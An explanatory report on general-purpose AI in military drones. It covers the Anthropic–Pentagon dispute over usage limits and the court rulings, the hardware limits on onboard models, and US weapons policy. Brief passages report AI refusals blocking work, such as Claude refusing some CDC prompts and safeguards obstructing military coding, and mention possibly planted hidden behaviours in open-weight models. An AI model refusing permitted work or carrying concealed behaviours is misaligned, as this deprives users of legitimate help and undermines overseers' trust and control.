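Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly technical. The company said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave an ethical reason, saying that dropping the limits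 would erode its founding purpose. The surveillance limit rested partly on the concern that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

Transformer illustrates the technical case by comparing such weapons with Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo collected millions of miles of driving data, trained its cars on it and tested them under human supervision, yet they still work only in places the company has mapped carefully. Nobody has trained and tested general-purpose language models for combat in a comparable way. The comparison is fair on the amount of testing, but it is less useful for deciding what standard a weapon should meet, because the alternative to an autonomous weapon may be a frightened soldier or an artillery barrage.

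The Pentagon wanted authority over how it used AI. In a memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and, by an account the government did not dispute, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

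These threats are hard to reconcile, because the armed forces need to remove a supply-chain risk, but the Defense Production Act threat implied that they could not do without Claude.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation that day and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here."

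### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair process.

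Her findings of fact matter to anyone who may have to investigate a military model's decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do either. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't access, change or shut down the model, or read what users type. It also has no technical way to enforce its terms. The military version of Claude assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If Claude contributed to a bad decision, the evidence would be in the Pentagon's records, which Anthropic could examine only if the Pentagon shared them.

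In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while the case went on. During oral argument in May, two of the three judges treated the unreliability of language models as a point in the government's favor. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". These descriptions apply to Claude and its competitors alike, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

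The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He and Rao had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Disagreeing with Lin, they also found that the government had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

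Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or hostile acts, like the words around it in the law. Otherwise, the government could use the label against any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could reach a software company merely because it can send out updates.

Henderson has the better argument, at least about consequences. Makers of language models train them to refuse some requests, and these refusals are among the few protections that work even when no person is watching. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that builds in a refusal for safety reasons gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. But the majority was dealing with a real problem. Unlike a contract term, which everyone who signs can see, a trained refusal may first appear in the middle of a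 mission. A milder case had already occurred in civilian government in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. It does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.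 The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

### OpenAI's cloud-only rule

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. One of its limits closely resembles Anthropic's: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." OpenAI said it would enforce this partly by running its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer.

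The reasoning, according to Transformer, is that a weapon making its own decisions in battle must carry the model that makes them, because an enemy could disable a weapon that relied on a data centre by cutting its radio link. This argument has some merit, since a model that steers, like AerialVLA, is of little use over a link that fails for a minute at a time.

But a model that assigns tasks doesn't need such a link. In the flood example, the model could run in a data centre a thousand miles away and send each drone its village and its minimum distance from the hospital. If the link then failed, the drones would carry on with their tasks, and the model's interpretation of "worst hit" would still determine where they flew. If the drones were armed and their own software could recognise targets, the remote model could shape an attack in the same way.

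Anthropic rejects OpenAI's premise on similar grounds. Transformer quotes an article in The Atlantic that describes the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because battlefield networks can connect drones to data centres and armies will want to keep that connection. It also cites The Verge, whose source said that most decisions leading up to a strike can be made in the cloud even when the last one is made on the drone.

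A cloud-only rule therefore largely does what OpenAI intends if "direct" means steering a weapon in its last seconds, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved if the word also covers choosing which vehicles go where and what they look for. Under this broader meaning, even the translation role in the Orchestrator contest could count as directing, at least when the vehicles are armed and choose their own targets.

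According to AI CERTs, the contest requires systems to work without a connection. If that is right, a cloud-only translator would fail as soon as the connection was lost, and OpenAI's partners would need another model on or near the vehicles.

OpenAI says that keeping its models in the cloud also lets it run and update classifiers, separate programs that flag forbidden uses. That would give it more influence after delivery than Anthropic had over Claude. But The Verge's source said a classifier could not block a use that the government had judged legal, and can't tell whether a person reviewed a decision before a strike. A request to rank four locations, for example, looks much the same whether or not an officer will read the answer.

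OpenAI's other protection, human control "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires" it, has a similar weakness because the Pentagon writes its own policy. ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons. The protection could therefore become weaker or stronger without any change to the contract.

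### Who should judge reliability

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows more than its customer about how its model fails, because it trained Claude and has watched it go wrong in testing. Its warning also went against its financial interest. Suppliers normally have good reason to say that their product is ready, but Anthropic told a large customer the opposite. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company presented evidence of possible contract losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A supplier doesn't need command authority to act on such a warning, since it can decline to sell for one purpose and the buyer can go to a competitor.

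The Pentagon's best argument starts with the fact that Anthropic does not know the mission, the enemy, the other safeguards in place or how well the alternatives perform. A model that fails 2% of the time may be unacceptable for one job and much safer than existing methods for another. Military officers, unlike Amodei, also answer to elected officials and to the laws of war for what their weapons do. And someone has to interpret a supplier's restriction, possibly in the middle of an operation, when nobody agrees on the exact definition of an autonomous weapon. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage terms, but a commander would reasonably dislike having to make that call. Thayer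 (2026) argues along these lines in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by keeping control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon has the stronger claim to make the final decision about its own weapons. But its "any lawful use" term doesn't address Anthropic's objection, because a model can perform badly at a use that is lawful in principle. The term permits the Pentagon to use a model but does not by itself require anyone to establish whether the model works. Neither court ruled on that question.

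The government's case in court was hard to reconcile with its claim to be the better judge. The government argued that Claude might contain hidden biases or drift in ways that the Pentagon would not notice. Yet the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and Lin observed that the government never explained why those tests would miss such problems. If the tests are good enough for the Pentagon to overrule a supplier's doubts, they should also provide some reassurance about the supplier's honesty. Testers can measure an ordinary failure rate with enough trials, whereas a deliberately hidden behaviour might appear only in a situation that nobody tried. But a swarm in combat will also meet untested situations, which was much of Anthropic's point.

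A better contract would require the supplier to disclose the failures it knows about, and the Pentagon to test the model in its intended role and record why it accepted the remaining risk. The supplier would stay free to refuse a sale. In existing tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, evaluators give Claude prompts that imitate real uses and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests suit a model that summarises reports for an officer, but an orchestrator needs longer trials, with ambiguous orders and failing radio links, because one wrong answer near the start can send every vehicle to the wrong place.

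## Whether a general-purpose model can run on a drone

OpenAI's promise to keep its models off drones matters less if capable models are too big to fit on one. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines whether they are too big and how long that will last. In the paper, "contested environments" are places where a drone has a poor connection to remote computers, or none, often because an enemy is jamming the signal. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, can attempt many kinds of task without separate training for each, so it might cope when a mission departs from the plan.

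GovAI finds that general-purpose models are not yet capable or fast enough to match human drone operators. Small, narrow models react quickly but can't handle many of the complex battlefield decisions. Large models can take context into account, but they have not yet performed reliably in varied conditions and are too slow for many of a drone's jobs. GovAI still expects armed forces to field imperfect systems, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly troops.

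A Swedish test in January 2026 shows how much a narrow system can do. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a small BAE Systems drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and struck it. People had set the mission's limits, and a pilot with a working radio link stood by but did not step in. The result is compatible with GovAI's finding, because ranking objects on a test range is much easier than deciding whether a lorry near a village is a target at all.

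The evidence on large models is changing faster. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass a drone benchmark from Andon Labs in September 2026. The possibility that language models can operate drones can no longer be safely ruled out. But Astra runs in data centres, so a drone that uses it needs a radio link, and passing a benchmark doesn't show that it would work in combat.

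Drone developers are cautious too. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 of them in 15 countries. Calculating from the reported percentages, 31 had never tried to use a language model. About half of those cited the models' poor performance, and slightly more said their existing technology was already sufficient. Of all 52, 82.7% preferred a hybrid arrangement, with a model assisting aboard the drone, over giving a model direct control.

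### Memory, delay and power

The AI that makes headlines usually runs in data centres with plenty of computing power and electricity, as Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, point out, and drones have little of either. Memory is the easiest limit to calculate. A computer normally holds all of a model's learned numbers (its parameters, or weights) in memory while the model runs:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

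Developers often store each parameter in two bytes but can round it to fit in half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. The table applies the formula to the models in Scout AI's Fury and to Kimi K3. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each |
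|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Fury's onboard models | 10 billion | 20 GB | 5 GB |
| Size of Fury's planning model | 100 billion | 200 GB | 50 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

A 10-billion-parameter model can fit on a compact onboard computer, but Kimi K3 would fill 22 computers with 64 GB of memory each, even after its weights are rounded to lower precision. The drone also needs memory for the text and pictures the model is processing and for its other software.

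Larger models are also slower on the same hardware. To generate each token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, or only part of them in some designs. If a board can read 100 GB a second, reading 5 GB of weights for each token takes at least 0.05 seconds, so a 60-token answer takes at least three seconds. With 20 GB of weights, it takes at least 12 seconds.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) measured a delay of about four seconds per decision for the fastest generative model on a small board, and about seventeen for another. A drone flying at ten metres a second covers 40 metres in four seconds and 170 metres in seventeen. The paper considers occasional mission decisions, not steering, so either delay might be acceptable if the drone can safely carry on or hover. The delay would be more serious for a drone flying an outdated plan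 in strong wind on a limited battery.

*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) tests one 11-billion-parameter model on two kinds of hardware. In the cloud, the model succeeded every time. On a small graphics card without enough memory, it was too slow for the task. Its average delay rose to 31.4 seconds, and long delays left drones hovering in loops until they drifted.

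Power is the third constraint. A data-centre graphics processor can draw 300 to 380 watts or more, against 5 to 25 watts for a small board, according to *Cloud to Edge* (2026). *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) reports that onboard electronics get only about 5–15% of a drone's total power. Suppose a drone draws 200 watts in flight and its battery holds 200 watt-hours, enough for an hour. Adding a 25-watt board cuts the flight to about 53 minutes. Adding a 300-watt processor cuts it to 24 minutes, and the processor's weight would shorten it further.

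Moving the model to a remote computer avoids most of these limits but makes the drone depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or exploit. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

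GovAI therefore expects the most sophisticated autonomy to come first from remote computers and from small numbers of large, expensive vehicles that can carry better hardware. It expects small, cheap drones to run more limited models onboard.

### The forecast of one to three years

GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before most drones can carry AI systems as capable as today's best models, assuming current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency continue. This estimate covers only whether the models would fit aboard. They would also have to become faster and better at drone tasks.

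A rough calculation shows how much progress this could require. Suppose Kimi K3 represents today's frontier and a drone has 64 GB of memory for the weights. The rounded model is about 22 times too large, so the memory needed for the same ability would have to halve about four and a half times. Reaching that point in three years would require a halving about every eight months, and reaching it in one year would require a halving in less than every three months. A drone with only 8 GB would need more than seven halvings. These figures are illustrative and are not GovAI's.

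Progress could be slower if compressed models keep their benchmark scores but make more mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings. It could be faster if better chips arrive, or if developers train small models specifically for flying. A drone doesn't need a frontier model's knowledge of case law or poetry, so useful autonomy might arrive before a frontier model fits aboard. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a research roadmap from an expert workshop, lists advances in onboard AI as one of three routes to its 2035 goals and sets milestones for 2028, so its contributors evidently think this will take coordinated work.

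GovAI identifies the American company Nvidia's Jetson modules as the most widely fielded chips for onboard AI, and says China and Russia use them too. Russia's Lancet drones contained smuggled Jetsons despite sanctions, according to the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. Better onboard chips could therefore speed up drone autonomy in several countries at once.

### Records and questions when the link fails

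GovAI's findings cover what drones can carry and do. Their consequences for explaining a drone's decisions must be inferred, but most follow directly from where the model runs.

Records are easiest to keep when the model runs on a remote server. The server can store every request, picture and answer with the model version, and this log survives if the drone crashes. An operator can also question the model without using the drone's computing power. But the server only has what the drone sent, so if the link fails two minutes before an accident, the log won't show what the drone's own software did after that.

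An onboard model can keep a log even while the drone is jammed, and the log can be small. A drone that makes a decision every four seconds for 20 minutes makes 300 decisions, and saving a 200-kilobyte picture with each one takes 60 megabytes. Recovering the log is harder, since the drone may crash behind enemy lines or, like Scout AI's, explode on its target. The owners would still have a copy of the model, but they couldn't rerun the decision without the pictures and other inputs. The drone could send short summaries during flight, though transmitting makes the drone easier to detect.

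Outside investigators may have only wreckage. Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted Russian V2U drones had onboard computers able to run AI software but lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes from this and the drones' behaviour that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. (That system need not contain a language model.)

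In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). It was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. A lack of radio parts can show that nobody was controlling such a drone, but not whether its software misidentified the victims or what it mistook them for.

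An operator who wants an explanation during a flight needs a working link and enough time. Suppose an onboard model takes 0.05 seconds per token and uses 150 tokens to explain a turn. The answer takes 7.5 seconds. During that time, a drone moving at 10 metres per second flies 75 metres and has less computing power for its next decision. That delay may be fine on a survey flight, but it is far too long just before a strike. Under heavy jamming, the question never reaches the drone. Operators would have to ask questions before launch, or at an agreed point where the drone can wait.

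The mixture of remote and onboard models that GovAI expects would split the record of decisions between two logs. A remote model might assign a search area, and a smaller onboard model might take over when the link drops. An investigator would need both logs, synchronised clocks and the exact time of the handover. Otherwise the investigator might attribute the onboard model's turn to the remote model.

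### Chinese models with public weights

American companies generally keep the weights of their best models private, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or customise the model, as Scientific American explains. Open-weight models therefore suit drones that have to work offline.

GovAI describes several obstacles to using the leading American models. Drone developers can't train them further on military data, and the models' safeguards get in the way when developers use them to write military software. The companies that make the models also put little effort into making them run outside data centres, and may refuse to allow them in combat zones, where an enemy could steal the weights. Open-weight models avoid many of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese. GovAI warns that the US military may have to choose between Chinese models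 and possibly inferior American ones.

For drones, the important comparison is between the best Chinese and American models that fit in a few gigabytes. Kimi K3 briefly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard, but it is far too large for a small drone, so it is a poor example of this threat. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* provides stronger evidence, finding that Chinese open-weight developers prioritise models that need less computing power.

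The United States has alternatives. The US military and its contractors were interested in using OpenAI's open-weight models securely offline, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released another open-weight model in July.

Having the weights helps with traceability because an army can keep the exact version that flew and rerun it years later without asking the supplier. But the weights don't reveal everything the developer trained the model to do. An army could reproduce a Chinese model's decision and still not know whether someone had planted the behaviour behind it.

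### Testing, and the case against helping

GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future because AI models remain brittle in unpredictable conditions. It also advises the Pentagon to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh, realistic settings.

Such tests have to measure accuracy and delay together. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* recommends measuring how often a model chooses the right action before a stated deadline, during sustained use and while the board handles other work. If a model is right 95% of the time and meets the deadline 60% of the time, and the two are independent, it gives a timely right answer in 57% of cases. Testers could also cut the link during a flight, then check whether investigators can reconstruct the flight without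 access to the drone.

Steckler (2026), a GovAI scholar writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI.

More contentiously, GovAI suggests that AI companies consider giving vetted defence firms coding tools with fewer restrictions and developing models for the military that need less computing power. It accepts that speeding up autonomous drones raises valid safety concerns, but asks companies to weigh these against the risk that the military will otherwise rely on less reliable American models or on Chinese ones with dangerous vulnerabilities.

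*Mind the Gap* (2024) makes part of the opposing case. Commercial models already contribute to military surveillance and targeting, where failures can kill civilians or escalate a conflict, and nobody can reliably prevent these models from spreading such capabilities. Putting the models on drones adds another way to steal them, because an enemy that captures a drone intact may recover the weights.

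Restrictions on use are also imperfect. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted a Russian group using Claude to develop software for an autonomous swarm of attack drones. The project included a small onboard language model. Anthropic blocked the accounts, but the work had begun in mid-May. The case supports GovAI's recommendation that companies closely monitor how adversaries use coding tools for drone development.

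Companies can also lose capabilities through distillation, which Toner (2026) defines as prompting one model to get outputs for training another. In testimony to the Senate, she cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms, including Moonshot, had used more than 24,000 accounts to do this. Refusing to help the Pentagon would not stop either problem.

GovAI's argument is strongest when the military would field an autonomous drone anyway, because a better model might then make fewer fatal mistakes. It is weaker when a person is in control because no model is good enough, since supplying a better one could remove that person. This may be common, as GovAI itself says today's models still can't match human operators. Helping the Pentagon build better tests would carry less of this risk, because a test can also show that a drone isn't ready.

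## What United States policy requires of AI in weapons

Published United States rules on military AI require testing, training, documentation and staff who can explain the technology. Most of these duties apply to the weapon as a whole. No published rule requires a detailed justification of every decision an AI system makes, though it is often claimed that defence policy does. A language model could hardly direct an armed drone under such a rule, because the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

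The main policy document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. The directive binds the armed forces and the rest of the department. It affects a company such as Scout AI when the Pentagon wants to develop or field the company's product as a weapon.

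### Who selects the target

The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. It therefore doesn't apply to the drone that photographs a bridge, the eight drones checking flooded villages, or a model that summarises reports for staff officers.

Within that scope, the main distinction is who selects the target. A weapon that can select its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track objects, point out possible targets to the operator and choose when to fire. A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain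 model.

If an operator orders a system like Fury to "destroy the truck at the north end of the clearing," the operator has chosen the target. A weapon built to carry out only orders of this kind could count as semi-autonomous, even though a model on the drone must identify the truck in the camera image. "Destroy any supply trucks on this road" leaves the selection to software, so a weapon designed to accept that order is autonomous.

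Ordinary language makes it easy to cross this line by accident. "Destroy the trucks by the bridge" could mean the two trucks the commander saw an hour ago, or whichever trucks are there when the drone arrives. The commander has selected the targets only if the order has the first meaning, and a language model that translates the order may pick a meaning without asking the commander. The directive classifies a weapon by how its designers intend it to operate, so one misread order wouldn't change the weapon's category. If the drone hit the wrong trucks, that would be an "unintended engagement" under the directive. But a developer who claims the semi-autonomous category for a weapon that takes orders in plain language should have to show how the weapon handles ambiguous orders.

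### Human judgment and the senior reviews

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the targets, area and length of a mission, then letting the weapon operate on its own. NDTV, which carried a Bloomberg report on Pentagon targeting policy, describes this standard as far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

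The directive requires the weapon to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. This requirement comes closest of any in the directive to governing individual outputs, because the weapon must meet it while operating. A clock and a geofence can enforce the limits on time and area, but not a restriction that the commander took for granted and never typed. Boulanin expected a generative model to break restrictions of this kind.

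Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also look for evidence from realistic tests, a way to monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings, and a finished legal review.

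Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles, crewed or uncrewed, provided they engage only equipment. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. An orchestrator that selected targets for an attacking swarm would fit none of these exemptions, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

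An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the original approval. The directive does not specify whether replacing one language model with another is a substantial change. A new model can misinterpret orders that the old one interpreted correctly, so treating every replacement as a routine patch would be a mistake. But sending every update to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would be unworkable. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the tests after each update and send the weapon back for review if its behaviour has changed significantly.

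Outsiders can't see how officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When civil society groups asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems.

### The clause that mentions explanation

The word "explainable" appears once in the directive, in a requirement that designers choose appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". What counts as appropriate depends on how much harm an unintended engagement or unauthorized interference could cause.

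This clause is much narrower than a duty to justify every decision. It applies to technologies and data sources, and doesn't mention plans, decisions or outputs. The relevant staff must be able to explain the technology, but the weapon doesn't have to produce reasons of its own. An engineer could meet much of the requirement by describing how developers trained the model, what information it receives, how often it fails and what fixed limits apply to it.

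Even this requirement is hard to meet with a language model. "Data sources" could mean the training data, the maps and sensor readings that the weapon uses in the field, or both. If it includes training data, the buyer of a commercial model will have difficulty complying, because AI companies rarely disclose in full what they trained their models on. Open-weight models don't solve this, since publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal which documents it was trained on. The directive also doesn't specify how detailed the engineer's explanation must be. An account of the training and test results may be enough, or the engineer may have to explain how the model arrives at an answer, which nobody can yet do in full for a large model.

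Senior reviewers must verify two lists of requirements, and neither list repeats the clause. The fielding review does cover the operator's screen and controls, which must be easy for trained operators to understand. Operators must also get "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Status could mean that a drone is searching or has lost its radio link. An operator can know this without knowing why the model preferred one truck to another.

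The directive's example of a good interface clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such an interface would be clearer than the public accounts of Fury, which do not make clear whether a person, a fixed rule or a model released the explosive charge.

### What "traceable" and "reliable" mean to the Pentagon

AI in these weapons must also be consistent with five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

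The Pentagon's "traceable" principle is mostly about understanding, although engineers often use the word for the ability to reconstruct what led to an action. The relevant staff need an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its developers made it and how it operates, and they need methods, data sources and documents that they can audit. A unit could go far towards satisfying this with good training and thorough design documents, even if it kept no log of any particular flight. If nobody in the unit understood the model, even a complete log of the bridge flight would not satisfy the principle.

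The "reliable" principle requires an AI system to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it is in service. This requirement suits an image recogniser better than a general-purpose model. Testers can sample a use such as "turn a spoken order into a route within this area", but "respond sensibly to whatever happens" is too open-ended to test well. If applied strictly, the principle would push developers towards narrow roles like the translation job that OpenAI reportedly had in the Pentagon's swarm contest.

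The directive's testing requirements are also hard to apply to language models. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and, after any later change, confirm that critical safety features still work. They must also identify new "operating states" and may have to retest the whole system if the possible transitions between states change. The idea of operating states suits an autopilot with modes such as search, return and land, but it poorly describes the inside of a language model, which can respond to an almost endless variety of sentences. Engineers can make the approach work by surrounding the model with software that permits only a few modes, but the tests then evaluate that software more than the model.

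The directive requires a weapon to function "as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This requires predictability but not determinism. Developers must also reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its objectives, though the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It adds that reducing unintended engagements does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

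The table sorts the main duties by what they apply to.

| Duty | Applies to | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing, repeated after changes | The whole system | Small changes in wording can change the result |
| Senior review, unless exempt | The whole system, before development and before fielding | The model may change after approval |
| Technologies and data sources that staff can explain | The whole system | The supplier may not disclose the training data |
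| "Traceable" | The whole system and its documents | Staff may understand the software around the model better than the model |
| "Reliable" | The whole system, throughout its service | General-purpose models have no natural list of uses |
| Understandable controls and feedback on status | The design of the system, for the operator's benefit in each use | Status does not reveal why the model chose something |
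| Ending an engagement, or asking the operator, when it can't stay within limits | Each use | The order may leave some limits unstated |
| Care and compliance with the law of war by commanders and operators | Each use | People may rely on a fluent but false account |

No duty in the directive requires a written reason for each output.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Its policy has four parts: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The last two matter more here, because adoption and adaptation are about getting commercial and open-source models into use quickly.

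Under assurance, AI has to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines all four words:

- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives.
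- Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does, and what results from it, and to correct it.

An agency could meet all of these sensible goals without being able to explain a single output. Developers already steer language models through training, although they can't fully explain the models' answers. Robustness is also a more ambitious goal than the Pentagon's "reliable" principle, which calls for tests within well-defined uses. Robustness includes performance in conditions the system wasn't intended for, and testers can try some of those conditions but can't list them all.

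Assurance also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This term follows the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. As long as someone keeps the approvals, investigators should also be able to use them to tell which version of a model was running on a given day.

The accountability paragraph concerns civil liberties and contains no duty to account for a decision on the battlefield. It forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting "these obligations". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses even the language on rights as "lip service".

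Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he calls the assurance standard precise, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The memorandum orders some of those means, including an AI test range and standard methods for testing and validation. Nguyen thinks Congress should write the memorandum's main elements and the revised weapons rules into law.

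The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. A law firm suggested in a summary on Mondaq that the update could radically change American policy. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update, so the 2023 text still applies.

The memorandum says little about what a new version would contain. It requires the update to respect the chain of command and stay consistent with the four-part policy. Since that policy doesn't mention explanation, the Pentagon could keep or drop the "explainable" clause without contradicting the president's order. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex and a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems. Either could contain duties missing from the public texts.

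### AI that starts the action

The Pentagon doesn't always announce changes to its rules. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on targeting, the process by which the armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not release it. The public learned of the changes in June from a Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried.

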